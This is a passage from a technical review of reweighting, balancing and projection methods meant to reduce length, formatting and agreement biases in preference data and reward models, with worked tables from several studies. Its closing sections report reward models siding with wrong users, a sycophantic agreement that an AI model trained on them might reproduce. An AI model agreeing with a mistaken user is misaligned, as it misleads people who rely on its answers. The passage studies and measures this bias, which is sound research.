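The problem barely shows up on an ordinary held-out test, where accuracy falls by 1.7 points from the top row to the bottom, compared with 6.7 points on conflicting pairs. Conflicting pairs are harder even without any correlation, so the fall within the last column measures the damage better than the gap between the last two columns. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, close to the third row.

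The worst training set might still have enough overlap for weighting. If 14% of its pairs conflict, giving conflicting and agreeing pairs equal total weight would leave an effective sample of about 7,400. This weighting would require knowing the two scores, and it was not tested in the experiment. Both features are parts of quality, so the result shows how limited overlap hurts a reward model, but not how much limited overlap matters for length.

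The second experiment concerns confounding by users' objectives, which can arise because users often write the prompts whose answers they judge. Medical experts, for example, may ask more specialised questions and also prefer more technical answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the helpfulness and harmlessness tasks in HH-RLHF, where each type of prompt comes with its own objective. An augmented version adds synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as the helpfulness of answers to harmful prompts.

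The researchers varied how often the objective matched the type of prompt, from 50% (no confounding) to 100% (the original data), with 30,000 training pairs at each level. They compared three reward models. The basic one takes the objective as an extra input. The second has a separate output for each objective on top of a shared representation of the text. The third adds a network that predicts the objective from this representation, and training adjusts the representation to make those predictions less accurate. The table gives accuracy on test pairs where the objective and the prompt type did not match.

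| Objective matches prompt type in training | Basic | Two outputs | Two outputs with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

With no overlap, all three models are only slightly better than chance, and the two more elaborate ones do worse than the simplest. When 10% of the training pairs are mismatched, the adversarial model gains 5.4 points.

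Adversarial training improves on the plain two-output model by 0.8 points without confounding and by 2.6 points at 90%, but not at all at 100%. It seems to help when there is a little overlap but can't make up for having none. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also say the two separate outputs make the model more robust to confounding. But that design's advantage over the basic model shrinks from 2.9 points without confounding to 0.4 at 90%, so the design may just suit the data better.

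Users' objectives affect whether a reward model can predict what one group of users would prefer on another group's prompts. But like the contexts in Le and colleagues' study, they can't explain why one response in a pair is longer than the other.

### More covariates, less overlap

A developer wants to measure as many differences between the responses as possible to rule out unmeasured confounding. But each extra covariate can also help predict which response is longer, and overlap shrinks as that prediction improves.

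Suppose each covariate is a simple comparison, such as which response has more technical terms. Suppose also that each one points to the longer response 60% of the time, and that the covariates' errors are independent. The table below gives the accuracy of the best possible guess about which response is longer, and the effective sample size per 1,000 pairs in a large dataset.

| Covariates | Best accuracy | Effective sample size |
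|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 960 |
| 5 | 68% | 775 |
| 11 | 75% | 473 |
| 21 | 83% | 141 |
| 41 | 90% | 7 |

No single covariate here is a serious threat to overlap, but 41 of them together leave almost nothing to work with.

D'Amour and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. In the simplest case, there are p covariates, uncorrelated within each exposure group and scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and the groups are equally large. Strict overlap then implies that the average difference between the groups' means is at most

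√(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4) / √p.

With η = 0.1 and p = 768, the number of dimensions in Fotouhi and colleagues' prompt vectors, the limit is 0.096, just under the 0.1 that Stoumpou and colleagues use as their threshold for good balance. Data with that much overlap would therefore be fairly well balanced before any weighting. Strong correlations between the covariates loosen the bound, because each covariate then adds less separate information.

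The conflict between overlap and confounding has no general solution. *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky, 2016) recommends a rich propensity model, since a simple one may miss confounding, but warns that the scores move toward 0 and 1 as the model becomes more predictive. D'Amour and colleagues show that if the exposure depends on only a few variables, such as which language model wrote each response, overlap in those variables is enough. But those variables must then account for all the confounding, which is a strong assumption about quality.

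### Embeddings that predict length

A language model's embedding is an appealing covariate because it summarises much of what makes a response good, but it may also predict length almost perfectly.

Reward models usually compute the score from the network's internal state at the last token of the response. *LARFT* (2026) used a simple regression to predict a response's length from these states in Qwen2.5-7B. The correlation between predicted and actual length was already high by the second layer and stayed high in later ones. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) tried to predict a token's position in the output from the model's internal state. *How Much is Left?* (2026) found that a linear probe can partly predict how many tokens a model has yet to write.

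These studies didn't test how well an embedding identifies the longer response in a preference pair. This should be easy when the gap is 400 words and harder when it is three. High accuracy would be a problem because, as D'Amour and colleagues show, no classifier can predict the exposure with accuracy above 1 − η under strict overlap with margin η. If a classifier picks out the longer response 99% of the time, the margin is at most 0.01, and some pairs may need stabilised weights of 50 or more.

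Gui and Veitch suggest keeping only the information in the text relevant to confounding. They train a network to predict the outcome twice, once with the exposure present and once with it absent. The propensity model then uses only these two predictions as covariates, instead of the text. This removes anything in the text that predicts the exposure but not the outcome, which can restore overlap.

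The method suits preference pairs less well than emails. It learns its covariates from the labels, so the weights are no longer input weights. If annotators prefer longer responses just because they are longer, the size of the length gap helps predict their labels, and the two predictions may retain much of the length information the method was supposed to discard.

### Remedies that change the question

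The standard remedies for poor overlap make the weights less extreme. Most of them do so by changing which pairs the answer describes, or by leaving some confounding in place. Li and colleagues write all such weights in a common form:

w = h(d)/e(d) if the first response is longer, and w = h(d)/(1 − e(d)) if it is shorter.

The function h sets the target population. With h = 1, the formula gives ordinary inverse weights, and the target is the whole dataset.

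*Trimming* sets h to zero for pairs with extreme propensities, for example below 0.1 or above 0.9. The developer then learns about the effect of length only among pairs where either response could plausibly have been longer. Li and colleagues cite a study in which this cutoff removed 90% of the sample. D'Amour and colleagues show that the share of pairs kept is at most (1 − accuracy)/cutoff, where accuracy is how often the best possible classifier predicts the exposure correctly. With 99% accuracy and a cutoff of 0.1, trimming keeps at most a tenth of the data.

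*Truncation* keeps every pair but raises propensities below 0.1 to 0.1 and lowers those above 0.9 to 0.9. According to *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches*, this reduces variance but adds bias that doesn't disappear with more data. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* found this trade-off in simulated survival data, where truncation steadied the estimates but reduced the influence of rare, informative cases. The truncated estimate is an average over a mixture of pairs that depends on the cutoff, and it may not describe any population the developer had in mind.

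*Approximate balance* keeps the original target but allows some imbalance. Kaul and Kim note that tight balance can shrink the effective sample, and that exact balance is generally impossible when there are more covariates than examples. Yang, Lei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk-Calibrated Balancing for High-Dimensional Causal Extrapolation* that tighter balance can also increase the final error. On single-cell data with 500 covariates, standard balancing weights concentrated on a few controls yet barely reduced the imbalance.

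The following example applies these remedies to 1,000 pairs in which the longer response is better 95% of the time, so every propensity is either 0.95 or 0.05.

| Method | Longer response is better, after weighting | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 95% | 1,000 |
| Inverse weights | 50% | 190 |
| Truncation at 0.1 | 68% | 392 |
| Approximate balance, allowing 60% | 60% | 279 |
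| Trimming at 0.1 | no pairs left | 0 |

Truncation doubles the effective sample size, but longer responses are still better about two thirds of the time, so a reward model could use length as a stand-in for quality.

*Overlap weights* use h = e(1 − e). A pair gets a weight of 1 − e if the first response is longer and e if it is shorter, so no weight exceeds 1. Li and colleagues prove that, if outcomes are equally variable in both exposure groups, these weights give the lowest variance of any weights in this family in large samples. If the propensities come from a logistic regression, the weights also exactly balance the average of every covariate in the regression.

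On the 1,000 pairs above, overlap weights are inverse weights multiplied by a constant, because e(1 − e) is the same for 0.95 and 0.05. Overlap weights help only when some pairs have better overlap than others. Suppose 500 pairs compare two similar language models, with propensities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another 500 compare very different models, with propensities of 0.98 and 0.02. The effective sample size is 145 with inverse weights and 519 with overlap weights. However, the second group's share of the total weight falls from 50% to 7.6%, so the estimate mostly describes comparisons between similar models.

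In medicine, this change of target can be sensible. *A framework for causal inference* (2020) describes the target population as patients in clinical equipoise, for whom doctors could reasonably choose either treatment. It also shows that overlap weights lose double robustness. The change is harder to justify for a reward model, because pairs that compare a short refusal with a long answer would get almost no weight. The model would learn little from them about when to refuse, even though it will have to score refusals once developers use it.

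### Diagnostics to report

Developers using input weights can check overlap before they look at any labels. They should start by plotting a histogram of the propensities and measuring how accurately the best classifier they can train identifies the longer response in held-out pairs. High accuracy rules out a comfortable margin of overlap. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that there is enough overlap, because a better classifier might be more accurate. Li and colleagues also suggest sorting the examples into tenths by propensity and comparing the predicted and actual rates of exposure in each tenth.

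The effective sample size should be reported by prompt type, response source and whether a response contains a refusal, as well as overall. In the example with two groups of 500 pairs, inverse weights give an overall effective sample size of 145, but 480 in the first group and only 39 in the second. It is also worth reporting the largest weight and the share of total weight held by the top 1% of pairs. If that share is near the 50% in the 99/1 example, someone should read those pairs, since a few labelling errors or odd responses could determine the result.

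If developers trim or truncate, they should report how many pairs this affected and what those pairs have in common, then recheck balance with the final weights. *Two-stage matching-adjusted indirect comparison* recommends plotting the weights and truncating them progressively to find a suitable cutoff. Similarly, developers could train a reward model at each of several cutoffs. If the preference for length changes substantially from one cutoff to the next, developers should report the whole range of results.

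## Do weights change what a trained reward model learns?

With enough overlap, weights can balance the training pairs, but a network trained on balanced pairs may still give the same scores as one trained on the raw pairs. In the example of 1,000 preference pairs, input weights had no effect on a reward model with separate bonuses for quality and length, but they roughly halved the bonus in a model that could reward only length.

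### When input weights make no difference

A model is *well specified* if some setting of its parameters, θ*, reproduces the true probability of every label. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, credit the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira with showing in 2000 that no weighted version of training then beats the unweighted one in large samples. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, sets out the main step of the argument. Let x stand for a prompt and its two responses. For any other setting θ,

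average loss of θ at x − average loss of θ* at x = KL(p_θ*(label | x) ‖ p_θ(label | x)) ≥ 0.

Since θ* has the lowest average loss at every x, it also has the lowest weighted average loss over all x, provided the weights depend only on x. Input weights meet this condition but label balancing doesn't, which is why label balancing could lower the length bonus by 1.30 in the same example.

Shimodaira's result applies to large samples. Ge and colleagues prove a similar result for limited data. If the model is well specified, no method improves on unweighted training by more than a constant factor. Their examples include logistic regression, the family to which the Bradley–Terry model belongs. For misspecified models, they show that weighting is the best method in some cases, but the proof requires an upper limit on the weights, which is the same overlap condition as before.

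Ge and colleagues argue that very large networks come close to being well specified, but *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) points out that flexible models can be misspecified too. When Cai and colleagues swapped the prompt for another one, some reward models still preferred the same response, and it is hard to describe those models as well specified.

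This example shows how weights can affect a network that measures quality imperfectly. Suppose annotators have no preference for length and pick the better response 84% of the time. Suppose also that the longer response is better in 70% of pairs, and that the network identifies the better response in only 80% of pairs, regardless of their lengths.

| Weights | Length bonus | Quality bonus |
|---|---|---|
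| None | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Input weights from the network's own reading of quality | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Input weights from true quality | 0 | 0.87 |

Without weights, the network rewards length to compensate for measuring quality poorly. Weights based on true quality remove this length bonus completely, while weights based on information the network already has have no effect. Input weights therefore help only if they add information about quality that the network lacks. This is awkward, because a developer who knows which response is better in every pair could use that knowledge as the label.

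### Repeated passes through the data

Large networks raise a second difficulty. They can often fit every training label, and then the loss has no minimum, because scaling up all the scores always lowers it a little more. For a pair whose chosen response leads by a wide margin m, the Bradley–Terry loss is close to exp(−m). Giving the pair a weight w makes it

w · exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log w)),

so the weight has the same effect as taking log w off the margin. In the 1,000 pairs, the larger weight is 2.33 times the smaller one, and log 2.33 is 0.85. That matters a good deal when margins are around 1 and very little once training has pushed them to 20.

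Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether this happens in real networks. They trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. The weights had a clear effect early on, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images classified as dogs showed no clear relation to them. Differently weighted networks agreed on 82% of test images, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% is somewhat inflated because it compares majority votes from groups of nine networks. Flipping 5% of the training labels made no meaningful difference, since the networks could fit the wrong labels too.

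Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern in text when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. But the most heavily weighted versions took over 100 passes through the training data to settle, and developers normally fine-tune BERT for three or four.

Some of the effect of weighting survived with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that keeps the margins from growing without limit. It did not survive with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Dropping examples from one class changed the final predictions, because a network can't fit examples it isn't trained on, but weighting that class down by the same factor did not.

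Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain these findings mathematically by the kind of solution gradient descent favours when many fit the data. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), weights still matter when training stops after a limited number of steps, because they alter the margins and bring the training data closer to the target population.

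Reward model training usually stops early. Zhang and colleagues made a single pass through their data, as did Wang, Donoway and Murfet, whose 74,508 pairs in batches of 64 amount to fewer than 1,200 steps. In a single pass, each pair contributes to one step, and its weight multiplies that contribution. Singhal and colleagues' reward models never became confident about most pairs, even over several passes, so the margins stayed small. Weights should therefore affect reward models, but the size of the effect will depend on the weights, the learning rate and the length of training. Byrd and Lipton make a similar complaint about regularisation, since developers cannot use the theory of weighting to work out how much of it gives the right correction.

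### Dropping pairs to balance length

In the oldest experiment on length, Singhal and colleagues balanced the labels by dropping pairs instead of weighting them. They sorted pairs by length gap into bins of 10 tokens. If, for example, the chosen response was 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, they dropped the surplus pairs at random.

They also tried a variant of the borrowed-response method, in which a prompt's own rejected response is treated as better than a chosen response from another prompt. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs and the correlation between score and length.

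| Dataset | All pairs | Balanced by length | Borrowed responses added |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5%, 0.72 | 52.6%, −0.13 | 62.5%, 0.35 |
| Stack | 70%, 0.55 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 72.6%, 0.37 |
| RLCD | 80%, 0.67 | 73.1%, 0.62 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing the WebGPT dataset left one reward model barely better than chance, which fits the earlier evidence that the model had learned little besides length. Bu and colleagues balanced the same dataset with a different base model and lost only about three points of accuracy, so balancing doesn't always lower accuracy that much.

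On RLCD, balancing hardly reduced the correlation between length and reward score. Balancing only stops length from predicting the label in the training data. Scores on new responses can still rise with length if the model rewards something that longer responses tend to contain. This may have happened on RLCD, where the losing responses came from prompts that asked for unhelpful answers.

The best result was on Stack, where responses averaged 148 tokens after PPO with the balanced reward model, compared with 257 after ordinary PPO and 203 before PPO. The shorter responses won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO, so a judge's bias toward length can't explain the wins. On RLCD, the balanced version won only 44%. Singhal and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model from early 2023 and fairly small datasets, and they concluded that the main obstacle was how little their reward models learned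 from the data.

### Removing formatted pairs

Developers worried about formatting could delete every pair that contains it, which is the same as giving those pairs a weight of zero. Zhang and colleagues tried this with bold text and lists, and lost 57% of their pairs. They compared the resulting reward model with one that has a separate output for formatting, similar to ODIN. The first two numeric columns show how often each model preferred the formatted version of otherwise identical responses, and the others show accuracy on parts of RewardBench with few formatting differences left.

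| Reward model | Bold preferred | List preferred | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Separate output | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Deletion removed the bias but lowered accuracy by four to eight points in every category. The separate output also removed the bias, with almost no loss of accuracy.

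As the opening section described, adding biased pairs to a clean dataset can also restore the bias, even when they make up less than 1% of the data. For lists, 0.14% of the data, or at most about 100 pairs, was enough to raise the preference from 51% to 71.5%. The filtered data has no pairs in which a response with a list lost to one without, so these few pairs are the model's only evidence about lists. Label balancing needs some pairs in which the list lost, so it couldn't have fixed this dataset.

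Some of the bias may predate training on preference pairs. In another of Zhang and colleagues' runs, a reward model trained without any bold text still slightly favoured it. Language models trained with DPO on the filtered reward model's labels used more bold text and lists than before. The starting model already favoured both, and reweighting preference pairs can't undo what a network learned before training on them.

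### Length weights inside DPO

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MWPO*, multiply each pair's DPO loss by a weight based on length:

w = σ(λ · (length of rejected response − length of chosen response)).

If the two responses are equally long, the pair's weight is 0.5. With λ = 0.005 per token, the weight is 0.27 if the chosen response is 200 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.73 if it is 200 tokens shorter.

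These weights use the label, so they can change the solution even when the model is well specified. In large samples, they amount to a fixed length penalty of λ per token. Entropy balancing on the label also amounts to a fixed length penalty, but here the developer chooses its size.

The full method combines the length weight with one that favours pairs where the model already gives the chosen response a higher implicit reward. With Mistral-7B, it achieved a length-controlled win rate of 23.8% against GPT-4, compared with 15.1% for ordinary DPO, and the average response fell from 1,719 tokens to 1,557. However, WPO, an existing weighting method with no length term, reached 23.5% with responses as long as DPO's, so the length weight may have done more to shorten responses than to raise the win rate. Compared with DPO, the full method reduced accuracy on school mathematics from 33.1% to 30.0%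 but raised the score on a test of truthfulness from 46.1% to 50.5%.

Xu and colleagues tested each weight alone in separate runs that trained only a small set of added parameters. The length weight made responses more than 20% shorter than DPO's at every strength. Moderate strengths also raised the win rate, but higher strengths produced answers so brief that they could leave out key information. The other weight made responses longer than DPO's, because pairs with a large reward margin tended to have a longer chosen response.

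Length weights clearly changed how the language models wrote, but Xu and colleagues didn't test whether the implicit reward became better at comparing a short correct answer with a long wrong one.

DORM, a 2025 method, learns its weights instead of computing them from length. According to Wang, Donoway and Murfet, it weights whole datasets rather than single pairs and aims to reduce noise. It is also designed for reward models that predict several separate ratings, so it provides little evidence about surface cues in Bradley–Terry models.

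### How patterning computes its weights

The strongest evidence that weights on individual pairs can reduce a style bias comes from *patterning*. Wang, Donoway and Murfet decide how the reward model's losses on a benchmark should change, then derive the weights meant to produce that change.

They began with an ordinary reward model, trained from Gemma 2 9B on the Skywork pairs. By adding noise to its parameters, they collected 400 nearby versions that still fitted the training data well. For each version they computed the loss on the training pairs and on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits of RM-Bench. They then calculated a *susceptibility* for each pair z and each split i:

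χᵢ(z) = −Cov(loss on split i, loss on pair z − average training loss),

where the covariance is taken over the nearby versions. If the loss on a pair and the loss on the Hard split tend to fall together, χ is negative. This predicts that giving the pair more weight would lower the Hard loss.

Next comes the target. A model that relies on style does well on Easy and badly on Hard, so the team asked for a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard, in the proportions t = (2, −1, −2). Write χ(z) for a pair's three susceptibilities and X for the table of susceptibilities for all pairs, with one row per split. The weight of pair z is

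ρ(z) = 1 + α · χ(z)ᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹t.

The inverse matrix accounts for how the three losses move together, and α, here 250, sets the strength of the weighting. Pairs count for more if they would push the losses in the desired direction and less if they would push them the other way. The team then trained a new reward model on the weighted pairs.

The susceptibilities reflect the purpose of OffsetBias, a group of 8,304 Skywork pairs written to counter style bias. On chat prompts, the pairs' average susceptibility was +0.026 for Easy, where style helps the model, and −0.074 for Hard, where style misleads it. Giving them more weight should therefore make the model worse on Easy and better on Hard.

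### What patterning changed

The table gives averages over five training runs. The second version sets a separate target for each difficulty level in each of five subject areas, for 15 targets in all. RewardBench 2 is a different benchmark with its own prompts.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
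| Patterning, 3 targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Patterning, 15 targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard but fell by 14.0 on Easy and 1.4 on RewardBench 2. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. Accuracy on Normal, where both answers have the same style, hardly changed. The reward model relied less on style but didn't get better at telling good answers from bad ones.

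Fairly mild weights were enough to do this. They had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.56, which implies an effective sample size of a little over three quarters of the pairs.

Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% on chat prompts but stayed at 29% on code. The weights acted mainly on length, even though RM-Bench also varies formatting. Pairs whose chosen response was longer tended to get lower weights (a correlation of −0.23). The correlations with lists and headings were weaker, and they nearly vanished among pairs of similar length.

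The gains are also partly specific to RM-Bench, because Wang and colleagues used it to set the target, choose α and score the result. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, but they consulted it when choosing the target and the strength.

Patterning's weights depend on the preference labels and on the benchmark's correct answers, so the theorem about input weights doesn't apply to them. Patterning isn't propensity weighting, because it doesn't model which response is longer or balance any covariates.

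Some of the change comes from relabelling rather than weighting. The formula gave 5.3% of the pairs, or about 3,900, a negative weight. For these, the team swapped the chosen and rejected responses and used the weight's absolute value. With 15 targets, the share of swapped labels rose to 18.1%. Swapping multiplies the gradient the formula prescribes by exp(f), where f is the model's current score for the originally chosen response minus its score for the other one. If the model favours the originally chosen response by 2 points, the gradient is 7.4 times as large as intended. The main results don't show how much of the gain came from reweighting and how much from relabelling.

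### Short refusals

The three-target version sharply reduced accuracy in one area, RM-Bench's harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response is to answer them. On the Easy split of these questions, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the weights and found 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, and 27% had their labels swapped, which taught the model to prefer the refusal. Nearly all came from WildGuard, a safety dataset, and concerned harmless requests. Pairs with a similar length ratio but no refusal had an average weight of 0.56, so length accounted for about 60% of the reduction in weight.

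The team then retrained with the weights of those 2,112 pairs set to 1. The drop on Easy shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, while the overall gain on Hard stayed about the same, at 14.6 points. This is good evidence for the diagnosis, and it also shows that the roughly 580 swapped labels in this group weren't needed for the gain.

Refusals have almost no overlap in length (see the previous section), so a correction that mostly targets length can do little to separate bad short refusals from good short answers. The 15-target version lost only 1.7 points here because it had a separate target for these questions, but it lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2.

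### Do the weights work for other models?

If the weights only corrected a fault in the data, they should help any reward model trained on those pairs. Wang and colleagues reused the three-target weights from Gemma 2 9B.

| Model | Change on Easy | Change on Hard | Change on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.7 | +16.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −16.0 | +13.6 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1 | +2.8 | −0.6 |

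The weights worked about as well on the other two Gemma models. On Llama, the gain of 2.8 points has a standard error of 1.6, so it could be chance. Llama-based reward models can be corrected, since SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside the network, gained 9.2 points on Hard with one of them. The weights seem to reflect how Gemma models learn from the Skywork pairs at least as much as they reflect the pairs themselves. The training settings also differed between the models, which may explain part of the gap.

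Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, and every new target requires another training run, whereas SteerRM requires no training. Reusing the weights within a model family spreads this computation over several models, and a developer could compute them on a small model and apply them to a large one.

### Weights based on length alone

Since the patterning weights were correlated with length, Wang and colleagues also tried weights computed from length and nothing else. This is the closest published test of simple cue weighting on a reward model. Let ζ be the chosen response's length minus the rejected one's, in standard deviations from the average gap. For pairs with ζ between −1 and 1, the weight was

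ρ = 0.966 − 2.47 · ζ,

and all other pairs kept a weight of 1. The slope comes from dividing the standard deviation of the patterning weights by their correlation with length. The table shows single training runs, so the figures for patterning differ slightly from the averages above.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
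| Patterning, 3 targets | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
| Length only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

Length weights changed this reward model a lot, raising its accuracy by 30 points on Hard, where the correct answer is the plainer one, and lowering it by 41 points on Easy. They also lowered its RewardBench 2 score by 9.4 points, while patterning lowered it by 1.5 in the same comparison.

This was a harsh version of length weighting. The weight falls below zero once ζ exceeds 0.39, so if the team handled negative weights as before, many pairs with a moderately longer chosen response had their labels swapped. The weight reaches −1.5 at ζ = 1, but pairs with larger gaps kept their original labels at full weight. No balancing method would produce such weights. Wang and colleagues say they didn't tune the baseline and that a different slope might give a better trade-off.

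Weaker length weights might come fairly close to patterning. If all the changes shrank in proportion, length weights that matched patterning's gain of 12.2 points on Hard would lower Easy by about 17 points and RewardBench 2 by about 4, compared with 14 and 1.5 for patterning. The real effects are unlikely to be proportional, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that much of patterning's apparent advantage comes from how strongly the baseline weights length. A sweep over several slopes, without swapped labels, would take a few training runs and no susceptibility calculations.

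### Reweighting compared with more data

Developers who can afford to collect better pairs may prefer that to reweighting. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models were trained on 26 million curated pairs, about 350 times as many as Wang and colleagues used. Their RM-Bench scores, which Wang and colleagues reproduce, set a high standard for any reweighting method.

| Reward model | Training pairs | Easy | Normal | Hard |
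|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, patterning with 3 targets | 74,508 | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 26 million | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 26 million | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 26 million | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The smallest Skywork model has about a fifteenth as many parameters as Gemma 2 9B, yet it nearly matches the patterned model on Hard and beats it by 17 points on Easy and 9 on Normal. The larger Skywork models are well ahead of the patterned model on all three splits. Curated data seem to have improved the models' judgement of content, which raises accuracy whether style favours the better response or the worse one, whereas patterning mostly traded accuracy on Easy for accuracy on Hard.

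The base model matters too, since the two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models differ by 16 points on Hard. Wang and colleagues say developers can add patterning to curation, but they tested it only on the smaller dataset.

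## Sycophantic agreement and the cues left out of the weights

A program can count words and list items, so developers can include length and formatting in the weights. Agreement is harder to include because they have to compare the response with what the user said and know whether the user is right to tell if the response should agree.

### What developers would have to label

Take prompts in which the user states a view. A response can then fall into any of four groups:

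| | Response agrees | Response disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| User is right | Correct | Contrary and wrong |
| User is wrong | Sycophantic and wrong | Correct |

To place a response in this table, someone has to find the view in the prompt, judge whether the response endorses it, and decide whether the view is right. A language model can probably do the first two steps. The third requires a trusted answer, which exists for arithmetic but not for matters of opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy.

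Responses that contradict a user who is right are probably the rarest, since a competent language model seldom writes them and a sycophantic one writes even fewer. If the data contain none, agreeing and disagreeing responses are compared only when the user is wrong, and the disagreeing one should always be preferred. A reward model could learn from these pairs that disagreement is better in general. Reweighting can't prevent this without overlap, because there are no examples in the missing group to upweight.

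Suppose a developer finds 1,000 pairs in which one response agrees with the user and the other disagrees, and the user is right in 800 of them. The annotators don't favor agreement and choose the correct response 84% of the time. The agreeing response then wins 672 of the 800 pairs and 32 of the other 200, or 70.4% overall. A developer who sees only this figure might use label balancing to bring it down to 50%.

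| Weights | Bonus for agreeing | Correct response's chance of winning, user right | Correct response's chance of winning, user wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| Label balancing on agreement | −0.87 | 69% | 93% |
| Input weights based on correctness | 0 | 84% | 84% |

Label balancing makes this reward model penalize agreement with the user, even though the annotators weren't sycophantic. If users were wrong in most of the pairs, the same procedure would add a bonus for agreeing.

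The input weights count each pair 0.625 times if the user is right and 2.5 times if the user is wrong. They change nothing here, because this reward model can recognise the correct response. A model that couldn't would learn a bonus of 0.87 for agreeing, only because these users are usually right, and the input weights would remove that bonus. They would not remove a bonus that came from annotators preferring agreement. If the annotators liked agreement as much as they liked length in the earlier example, the input weights would leave the full bonus of 1.27, and label balancing would turn it into a penalty of 0.39.

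No published study appears to have tested weighting as a way to reduce sycophancy. The distribution-matching penalty described earlier was tested on sycophancy, but only with prompts in which the user was right, so the test covered only the top row of the first table.

### How often reward models side with a wrong user

Fein and colleagues measured both rows using questions with known answers from four benchmarks. They kept the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest. They then added a correct or incorrect suggested answer to the user's message and checked whether the reward model now favoured that suggestion. A model unaffected by the user's suggestions would favour every correct one and no incorrect one.

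| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% | −3 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% | 41 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% | 72 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 89% | 59 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 100% | 41 |

All five models sided with wrong users on many questions they had been getting right. The AllenAI model and the smallest Skywork model distinguish right users from wrong ones about equally well, but the AllenAI model agrees with both about 15 points more often. Removing a general bonus for agreement might make the AllenAI model behave more like the Skywork model, with fewer errors when the user is wrong and more when the user is right.

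The Llama-based Skywork model rejected about one in nine correct suggestions. This could reflect a bias against agreement, but some of its original answers may have been lucky guesses that any change to the prompt would have altered.

### Which biases a projection removes

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove several biases without retraining. For each cue, they collected the network's internal states at the last token of responses with the cue and responses without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction p. They then replaced each state h with

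h′ = h − α · (p · h) · p,

and computed the score from h′. With α = 1, this deletes everything in the state that lies along the cue's direction.

The projection worked fairly well for length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list. In DeBERTa, it reduced the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. Reward models had been 22.6% less accurate on average when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", and the projection reduced this penalty in all five models. It also reduced position bias in three of them. With all three corrections applied together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

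Setting the strength α too high can make a reward model worse. In another test, the researchers attached a low, medium or high confidence rating to each correct answer and measured the correlation between the rating a reward model preferred and its accuracy. For the Qwen-based 8B Skywork model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1 but fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For the AllenAI model, it rose from 0.27 to 0.33 at α = 0.5 but fell to 0.10 at α = 1.

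For sycophancy, Fein and colleagues found no projection that reduced agreement with wrong users without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. This is probably because both groups in the left-hand column of the two-by-two table share a direction for agreement, so deleting it affects correct confirmations as well as sycophantic errors. Balancing labels on agreement has the same problem.

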